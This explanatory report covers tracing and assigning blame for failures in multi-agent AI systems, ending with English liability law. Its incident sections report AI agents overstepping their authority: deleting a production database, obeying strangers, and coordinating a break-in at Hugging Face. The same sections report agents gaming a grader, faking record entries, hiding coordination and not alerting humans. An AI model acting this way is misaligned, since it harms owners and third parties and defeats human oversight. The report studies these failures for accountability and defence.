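The retailer can estimate which decisions are worth paying a reviewer to approve. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, each two-minute decision costs £1. If one routine refund in 1,000 is wrong and loses the retailer £50, the expected loss is 5p per refund, so even a perfect reviewer would cost 20 times as much as she saved. If one large order in 1,000 is wrong and loses £180,000, the expected loss is £180 per order. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of these errors, the same share as Anthropic's testers caught, would still save about £24 for every £1 she cost.

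## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

If a reviewer misses the order for 10,000 kettles, the retailer has to find out what went wrong before it can repair the system or decide who should answer for the loss. The purchasing agent placed the order, but it may only have passed on another agent's mistake. *CoLFA* (2026) examined 1,032 multi-agent runs and found that 65.3% of the decisive errors in agents' decisions came from an agent other than the one that produced the final output.

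### What the log has to contain

For each step, a useful log records the agent, its model version, the input it received, its output, and any tool it called, along with the tool's reply. It also records the credential the agent used, so that investigators can tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or made a bad decision within it.

Logging inputs and outputs may not be enough to trace a failure, because an agent can receive correct information and misread it. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program working on the puzzle about US presidents' birthplaces correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read this as Honolulu and Quincy, which became the final answer. In the carton mix-up, if the supplier's log shows only that its agent received "1,000" and entered "1,000", nobody can tell where the unit "cartons" came from. The log also needs to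 record the unit that the agent inferred.

Guo and colleagues tested whether examining how each agent used what it received helps to find the faulty step. When they gave an AI judge only a map of which steps depended on which, its accuracy rose on three sets of failures and fell slightly on a fourth. Compared with the map alone, accuracy was 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points higher on all four sets when they added a check of whether the receiving agent in selected handoffs had introduced, inherited or repaired an error.

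An agent's written reasoning can also help. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked GPT-4.1 to find the faulty step in 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the step in 58.8% of runs when the log included the agent's reasoning and in about 15% when the log left it out. But researchers had planted these errors, and the reasoning may reveal a planted error more clearly than a natural one.

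Investigators then have to join the logs. An orchestrator can attach a job number to every handoff, and each agent can record which earlier message it was answering. These links are more reliable than timestamps because two systems' clocks may differ. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines such explicit links with others that a language model infers when a later step uses something from an earlier one. In one of its examples, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and step 19 gave a count of five when the answer was six. An investigator who follows the links back from the wrong count reaches step 16, where the agent's reading does not match the table.

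### Testing a suspected cause

Investigators who find suspicious steps in a log still have to show that one of them caused the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened anyway. A wrong forecast, for example, is a but-for cause if the loss would not have happened without it.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to define a decisive error. An agent's mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the task succeed, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. When a run contains several decisive errors, the researchers count the earliest as the cause.

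In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should run this test instead of imagining its result. Someone who only reads a log can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. They cite an experiment in which agents fixed 58.9% of software bugs when each repair started from correct code, but only 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier repairs. The difference is direct evidence that inherited mistakes caused some of the later failures.

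The retailer could restore its system to the moment before the forecast, correct the forecast and let the agents continue with a simulated supplier. It would need many reruns because the results vary. Suppose the order is far too large in 18 of 20 reruns with the original forecast and in 2 of 20 with the corrected one. The forecast error then made an oversized order much more likely, although one could occasionally occur even with a correct forecast.

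The reruns with the original forecast are essential because a restored system may not behave like the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

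The final result of the task was the same in every case, so the mismatches would not have changed a verdict based only on the outcome. The experiment also used a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a vendor's servers, and the retailer would then have to compare how often the loss occurs across many runs. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, that comparison may be impossible too.

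### Dividing responsibility between several causes

A failure can have several but-for causes. Suppose the forecasting agent wrongly predicts demand for 10,000 kettles, the orchestrator skips its check against past sales, and the purchasing agent skips its check against free warehouse space. A correct forecast or either check would have prevented the order, so all three faults are but-for causes.

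A failure can also have no but-for cause. Suppose a warehouse has room for 5,000 more kettles, and two purchasing agents, unaware of each other, each order 10,000. The warehouse overflows and has to close for a day. Removing just one order would not have prevented the overflow, so neither order is a but-for cause, although together they clearly caused the closure.

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that covers both situations. A cause's degree of responsibility is

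1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. Each duplicate order becomes decisive once someone cancels the other, so k is 1 and each order has a degree of one half. With ten such orders, each would have a degree of one tenth. The wrong forecast and the two skipped checks are already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

Those three degrees add up to 3, which is no help to someone who wants to divide a single loss. The Shapley share, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, always adds up to the whole. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, uses it to divide responsibility among agents. For contributor i out of N, the share is the sum, over every group S of the other contributors, of

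[|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of contributors in the group, and v is 1 if their actions alone would produce the loss and 0 otherwise. The formula amounts to adding the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often adding each one changes the result from no loss to a loss.

With the forecast and the two checks, the loss appears only once all three faults are present. Each fault comes last in two of the six possible sequences, so each receives a third of the blame. With the duplicate orders, whichever comes first causes the overflow, so each receives half.

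| | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast and each of two skipped checks | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| Each of two duplicate orders | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These numbers can help people decide what to repair. Fixing any one of the three faults would have prevented the first loss, but correcting only one of the two purchasing agents would not have kept the warehouse open.

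They are a poor basis for dividing blame because they depend on how the investigator describes the events. If she treats the two skipped checks as one stage, the forecast's Shapley share rises from a third to a half, although the forecast is the same. If she adds a third check, which the supplier skipped and which would also have stopped the order, the share falls to a quarter. If she asks about the money spent on surplus kettles instead of the overflow, each duplicate order becomes a but-for cause of its own part of the bill.

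The formulas also leave out knowledge and control, on which blame depends, so an engineer who deliberately disabled a check gets the same share as one who never learned it existed. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, taking into account what someone believed when they acted. The retailer would still have to decide who should have known about the check, and a court may have its own rules about who must prove what.

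### Common types of failure

Investigators can save time by looking first for faults already seen in other systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures into 14 types. About a third of the failures they found were breakdowns in coordination. For example, an agent might withhold information that another needs, ignore what another has told it, or guess at an unclear instruction instead of asking. The rest came from the system's design or from poor checking of results. The carton mix-up looks like a coordination failure, since the sales agent could have asked which unit the buyer meant.

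The researchers developed the types from 150 records, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a collection of more than 1,600. But a fault can be common without often causing failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the labels come from reading finished records, and that Cemri and colleagues found checking failures "frequently even in successful runs". The retailer therefore can't conclude that better coordination would prevent a third of its losses.

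### How well software finds the fault

Reading logs by hand is slow. To build Who&When, the first benchmark for automated tracing, three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled those by discussion. In 2025 tests by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, language models correctly identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the exact step in at most 14.2%.

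The best results of 2026 are much higher. Deng and colleagues' method identifies the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 cases and the right step in 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same accuracy for agents and 50% for steps. Its software selects the 20% of steps that look most unusual and shows an AI judge only those steps and their neighbours.

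Better models explain little of this progress. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log and asked for the faulty step, the models found it in 15% to 18% of cases. Their answers were within three steps of it in 61% to 73% of cases, compared with 69% to 72% for the researchers' own method. If a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, asking a model directly may be nearly as useful.

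A judge can name the agent responsible for a failure and still miss the step where it occurred. In logs from a hand-built system with an average of 5.7 agents per run, a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). An engineer relying on this judge would often know which agent to fix but not what to change in it.

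Those hand-built logs, some of which run to 130 steps, remain difficult. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the faulty step in 33.3% of them, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) in 32.8%, and Guo and colleagues in 31%. There are only 58 such logs, so these scores differ by about one log. FAMAS, an older method that compares repeated runs of the same task, scored 41.4% in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' comparison, but it found only 23.8% of the faulty steps in the other logs. It also needs the correct answer to the task, which a company investigating a real failure may not have.

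Scores are far higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark of 12,326 failures that researchers created by planting an error in a run. Jin and colleagues' method finds 91.4% of the faulty steps after training on other cases from the same benchmark. But Xu and Gao found that some of the benchmark's cases contain clues to where the error is. In 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. Models trained on these runs found at least 99.7% of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. In a different part of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues found that a progress record revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed this clue before testing.

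Xu and Gao did not test Jin and colleagues' method, which may not depend on such clues. Even so, the natural failures in Who&When are a better guide to what the retailer should expect, and on those the best software misses the exact step almost half the time. The retailer could use the software to list the likely steps, then test each one by rerunning the job.

A user's complaint can also narrow the search. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the user says went wrong and works backwards to the steps that could have produced it. If a warehouse manager wrote that the shops needed 1,000 kettles, for instance, the search would focus on every step that set or changed the quantity. The method also considers actions an agent should have taken but did not, such as a skipped check, which have no log entry of their own. A language model judges whether a repair would have worked,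 so the retailer would still need a rerun to confirm the answer.

### Where tracing breaks down

Most of these benchmarks expect one faulty step per run, but real runs often contain many errors. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs for the TRAIL dataset, or nearly six per run. The Who&When rule would identify only the wrong forecast, not the two skipped checks, because the forecast came earliest. It would identify no step for the duplicate orders, because no single correction prevents the overflow.

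Some failures develop through repetition, as when orders grow by 10% a week because each one feeds the next forecast. Correcting the order in week five would only restart the growth from a lower figure. Liao and colleagues' method includes a separate check for a related problem, in which agents keep repeating the same unsuccessful work. Without this check, the method's accuracy on the automatically generated logs in Who&When fell from 50% to 33.3%.

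In the carton mix-up, the records are split between two companies, and each company's log looks correct until someone compares the two. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls reach. The companies' contract could require both to use the same order number, keep every message as sent and as received, and share the relevant log entries in a dispute. In an open setting, the retailer may not know whom to ask for the other log.

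Even a complete set of messages can be hard to interpret. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents may drift into forms that people can't follow, or that agents may hide coordination inside ordinary-looking text.

A company that expects a claim against it has a motive to edit its logs. Alqithami's design stores the records in a ledger that combines the hashes of many entries into one short code, so a later change to any entry changes the code. The supplier or an independent party should also hold a copy of the code, because if the retailer held the only copy, it could edit an entry and compute a new code. Comparing the copies reveals later edits, but it cannot reveal that an agent recorded something false at the time or that a step was never logged.

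**Agents' own accounts.** Investigators can ask an agent what it did and why, but they have several reasons not to rely on the reply. Okada and colleagues studied a foraging game in which 800 agents made choices in pairs and then divided the credit or blame for each result. Like people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the difference was smaller than in people. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests showed less of this bias, but among agents that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were.

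An agent's view of its own responsibility was therefore a poor guide to how it had treated its partner, and Okada and colleagues caution against relying on such reports for oversight. Their study tested only one model and did not check whether agents gave false accounts of particular actions. AISI's finding that most models would not admit to cheating is more direct evidence that agents do this. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning. An agent that reviews its own log may overlook its mistakes for the same reason.

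### Harmful patterns in large networks

In a large network, investigators may need to explain a habit that has spread among the agents rather than a single bad order. For example, agents may start hoarding a shared resource or keeping prices high without anyone having programmed them to. Alqithami proposes a system that watches for sudden changes in behaviour, estimates which agents influenced each change, and adjusts those agents' rewards or rules.

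He tested it in 87,480 simulated runs, most with up to 100 agents and some with 500. When some agents were malicious, the system took a median of 71 steps to detect a broken rule. With 10% of agents malicious, it named the right agent as its top suspect 97% of the time. It was less successful at stopping the harm. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the share of harmful interactions in 96% of the conditions tested, but the median reduction was only 11.9%.

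The simulated agents learned by trial and error from rewards, so they were much simpler than agents built on language models. The system also infers influence from whether one event helps to predict another, which is weaker evidence than a rerun because two agents that react to the same news can appear to influence each other. It estimates Shapley shares from a small sample of the groups that agents can form, since 100 agents can form more than 10³⁰ groups, too many to calculate the shares exactly.

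### The privacy cost of fuller records

The details that help investigators can harm other people if leaked. A full log of the retailer's refund agent would contain customers' names, addresses and reasons for returning goods. The purchasing agent's reasoning might include the highest price the retailer would pay, which the supplier could use in negotiations. Employees may also object to such logs, since a record of every approval shows how quickly each reviewer works.

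Alqithami's design reduces the exposure by keeping the raw data with each agent and sharing mainly hashes. The retailer and the supplier could do the same and reveal only the entries for a disputed order, perhaps to an independent examiner. But if an entry contains only a quantity, the supplier can discover it by hashing every plausible number until one matches. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing and keeping that value secret until it needs to reveal the entry.

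The retailer also has to decide how long to keep the full text. Deleting it after a month and keeping only the hashes would limit what a thief could steal. The retailer could later use the hashes to prove that a surviving copy was genuine, but not to restore a lost one. If orders had been rising slowly for ten weeks before anyone noticed, the first six weeks of evidence would be gone.

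## What happened when agents exceeded their instructions

In a study published in February 2026, six laboratory agents obeyed strangers and damaged their owners' systems. In April, a coding agent deleted a small company's database. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a safety test.

### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that the company's customers depend on, along with the backups. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026).

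The founder, Jer Crane, says the agent afterwards wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had violated. This suggests that it had received rules against such actions, although agents' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable.

The agent used an access token that it found on a developer's machine. In his statement, copied on Readwise, Crane says that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on its web domains and did not know the token could also delete live data. The agent did not have to confirm the deletion. Railway, which hosted the database, kept the backups in the same place as the data, so one request deleted both. The newest remaining backup was three months old.

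Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the customer has all its data back.

Crane blamed Railway and Cursor. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system treated the agent like any automated script with a valid token. People who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Within about a week, Railway extended the 48-hour window to those requests, and its blog post *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives this incident as the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* interprets the post as Railway admitting some fault. PocketOS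 also contributed by leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it. A token limited to managing web domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided to do, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where it could talk to people and other agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Researchers had no authority over agents they did not own, but they could send them messages.

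The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it. The agent Ash detected that a researcher was posing as its owner in one chat. The researcher then opened a new private chat, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, and Ash obeyed him and deleted its own memory files.

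Some agents did far more than a request required. A researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after asking her to confirm, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Contact between agents both spread problems and prevented them. An agent named Ash adopted a set of rules that a stranger could edit, followed harmful instructions the stranger later added, and shared the rules with another agent without being asked. Two agents instructed to answer each other kept talking for at least nine days. But in another case, an agent named Doug warned another, Mira, that one researcher was making the same suspicious request to both of them. Mira, which had complied, asked its owner for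 guidance and said it would stop. Agreement between Doug and Mira was less useful when someone claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's account, because both agents checked by asking that same account.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. Better engineering could fix some of these weaknesses, for example by giving an agent its owner's permanent account number instead of a display name that anyone can copy. The researchers consider others more fundamental, because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

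The owners repaired the damage by hand. The paper leaves open whether responsibility for the leak lies with the person who requested the private emails or with whoever built the agent without enough safeguards. The study can't show how long such failures would normally go unnoticed, because the researchers caused them deliberately. It also does not estimate how often they occur. The software was at an early stage, and the owners had granted very broad access. The paper also describes five other cases in which the agents resisted an attack.

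### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions allowed no other method. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. To see everything the models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its products.

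According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software.

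Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacking agents ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems, took internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

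OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team sees such access and some message-board activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents and their message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
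| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and staff discover that someone has gained administrator access |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
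| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The alerts worked, but the people who received them did not see how serious the problem was. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not see its significance when they repaired the shared service in early July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came 22 days after the June alert. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's test three days later, when OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

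OpenAI's staff did not stop the intrusion. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### How the agents divided the work

The main message board began with one agent asking for ideas about its impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the newcomer became an orchestrator, assigning work to others although no person had given it that role. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and in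 a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared jobs and could call for a "HOLD" or a "VETO". In one case, an agent waited for another that was absent, announced a countdown and took over only when no agent objected. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted keys, and the board had 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. One agent acted on a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature proved only which agent had sent an order, and no agent had authority to order an attack.

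The agents' main shared goal was to fool the automated grader. Within hours, they had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the grader would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways around the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the grader there.

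Some agents put this shared goal ahead of their own tasks. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' chances of passing. Others persuaded one agent to end its run early for an experiment, even though it still had a very large budget. That agent judged the sacrifice "rational" because it thought its chances might already be close to zero.

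### Why they continued

Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them soon joined the attack. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers.

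Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents in Vaid's experiments similarly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use stolen credentials. One agent vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative, and the other agent obeyed.

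No agent in the records alerted a person, and only three to six considered it. Some reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task or that they had no way to do it. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated it as the authority. In the laboratory study, Mira did turn to its owner, which suggests that an easy way to reach a person might help. But the agents in OpenAI's test did not look for a way to reach a person, even when they noticed that they lacked one.

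OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. It had sometimes rewarded its models for getting around limits and had trained them to work together through an official tool. It believes they carried this habit over to unofficial channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the explanation comes from its own review, and the outside investigators did not examine training.

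### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. It also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators interviewed nine researchers, but they could not run the research model or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves.

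The investigators first had records from about 285 agents that OpenAI had selected. A later check by OpenAI indicated that these covered only about 30% of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 records chosen by a simple search, including some the investigators already had. The combined set of about 1,300 captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. It also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only then that some agents had faked entries in their own records. They found such entries in at least 96 records. All appeared to be small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the grader, not people.

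OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of training and budgets. The investigators state at the front of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report marks it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions.

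Another weakness is that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of the material. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives. Still, the investigators had unusually deep access for outsiders, months before OpenAI made its agreements with embedded assessors.

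### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also removed the shared software service from the test environment and restricted the agents' network access.

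OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, staff might have stopped the tests over the agents' internet access in May or their message board in June. In the plan, OpenAI also promises to clarify who can decide to pause or end an activity. In August, it was still developing tools to halt tests across the company, and it described its central stop system only in November.

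### What failed in each case

At PocketOS, a credential allowed far more than its owner knew, and the deletion took effect before anyone could object. The company noticed immediately but got its data back only because Railway could recover it. In the laboratory, agents had legitimate access to their owners' accounts but used it to carry out requests from people who had no right to make them. Narrower credentials would have limited the damage, but an agent that needs to read its owner's email can still show that email to a stranger.

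At OpenAI, the isolation between agents failed first, and then the human response failed too. The retailer would face a similar problem if a purchasing agent found another agent's stolen password on a shared drive. It would need to block use of the password, and it would need someone who understood why agents were exchanging passwords and had the authority to stop them all.

PocketOS and the laboratory's owners had chosen to use agents, but the harm also reached Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. It had to detect the attack and shut the agents out without knowing whose they were.

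### From a safety test to ordinary use

The agents in OpenAI's test lacked several protections that its customers have, so the incident does not show how often its products would behave this way. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the software and instructions of OpenAI's coding product reduced the rate more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked.

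These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, which designed the tests after learning what had gone wrong. They also measure how a model behaves, but much of the harm came from agents building on one another's discoveries. If the same reduction applied to all 700 attackers, seven would remain. One agent was enough to start the main message board, and one found the credentials the others used.

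The findings apply more directly to research and testing inside AI companies, where models often run without the protections that customers get. But some of the conditions also occur in ordinary work. On 8 May, before the first note, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. It tried to break into the shared software service. The PocketOS agent was working in an ordinary commercial product when it deleted the database. The retailer could test for this problem by asking its agents, with their usual safeguards on, for kettles that no supplier has in stock, and checking whether the agents report that they can't fill the order.

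## Who is liable under existing law

The purchasing agent owns nothing and is not a person in law, so anyone who suffers a loss because of it has to claim against a company or a human being. The retailer and the supplier have a contract, so they will mainly argue about what it requires. The injured delivery driver has no contract with either company and would have to prove carelessness or a defective product. The rules differ between countries, so we begin by assuming that everyone is in England.

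### Whether the order binds the retailer

A human buyer can commit her employer to a purchase if the employer authorised it, or if the employer's own behaviour led the seller to reasonably believe she had permission, which lawyers call apparent authority. Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, which requires a person, but a company that chooses to trade through software can still commit itself. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can make a contract even if no person has seen its terms.

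If an AI agent places a mistaken order, an English court would probably ask what the supplier could reasonably believe about the order, as it would with a human buyer. The result would then depend on how the mistake arose.

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent orders 10,000 kettles, and the supplier cannot know about its £25,000 limit | The retailer owes £200,000 |
| The agent places the same order, but its credential shows the supplier the limit | The retailer can argue that the order does not bind it |
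| The agent orders 1,000 kettles, and the supplier sends 1,000 cartons of ten | If a reasonable seller would have understood 1,000 kettles, the retailer can reject the other 9,000 |

A spending limit therefore helps the retailer in court mainly if the supplier can see it, although showing it also reveals how much the agent can spend. The standing supply agreement may settle the carton mix-up if it defines a "unit". If the evidence supports both readings equally, a court may find that the companies never agreed on a quantity. The retailer should also object quickly, because if it starts selling the surplus kettles, a court may conclude that it accepted them.

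The retailer might instead argue that the supplier must have known an order for 10,000 was a mistake. Singapore's highest court considered a similar argument in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*, after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Since a program cannot know anything, the court asked what the programmer had known, found that he had not known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. That program followed fixed rules. The test would be harder to apply to a language model, because nobody who set it up could have listed in advance the deals it might accept.

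### What a cap on liability changes

Suppose the supply agreement caps the supplier's liability at £20,000, the price of a normal order. If the supplier's confusion over cartons costs the retailer £50,000 in storage and lost sales, the retailer can recover at most £20,000. An English court can strike down an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms, but is less likely to do so if a large retailer negotiated the deal. If the retailer is bound by an order for 10,000 kettles, it still owes the price, because the cap limits only the damages the supplier owes.

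The retailer's contract with its AI vendor probably caps the vendor's liability too, often at a year's fees. With that cap, if the retailer pays £12,000 a year for the purchasing agent and proves that a fault in the agent caused the £180,000 loss, it would still bear £168,000.

Neither cap binds the delivery driver, because he didn't agree to either. English law also prevents a business from limiting its liability for injuries caused by its negligence. But a cap can change how the businesses split the payment between them. Suppose a court awards him £100,000 and finds the supplier 60% and the retailer 40% at fault. He can collect the whole sum from the retailer, which would normally recover £60,000 from the supplier. If the £20,000 cap covers claims of this kind, the retailer recovers only £20,000 and ends up paying £80,000, although it was only 40% at fault.

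### When a company's chatbot is wrong

Several courts have now dealt with companies that blamed a chatbot for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website said he could not, and Air Canada refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation. That finding required a duty of care, an untrue statement, a lack of reasonable care, and a loss that Moffatt suffered because he reasonably relied on the statement. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

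Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", as quoted in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It made no difference to the tribunal whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. The tribunal's decision is final but does not bind other courts.

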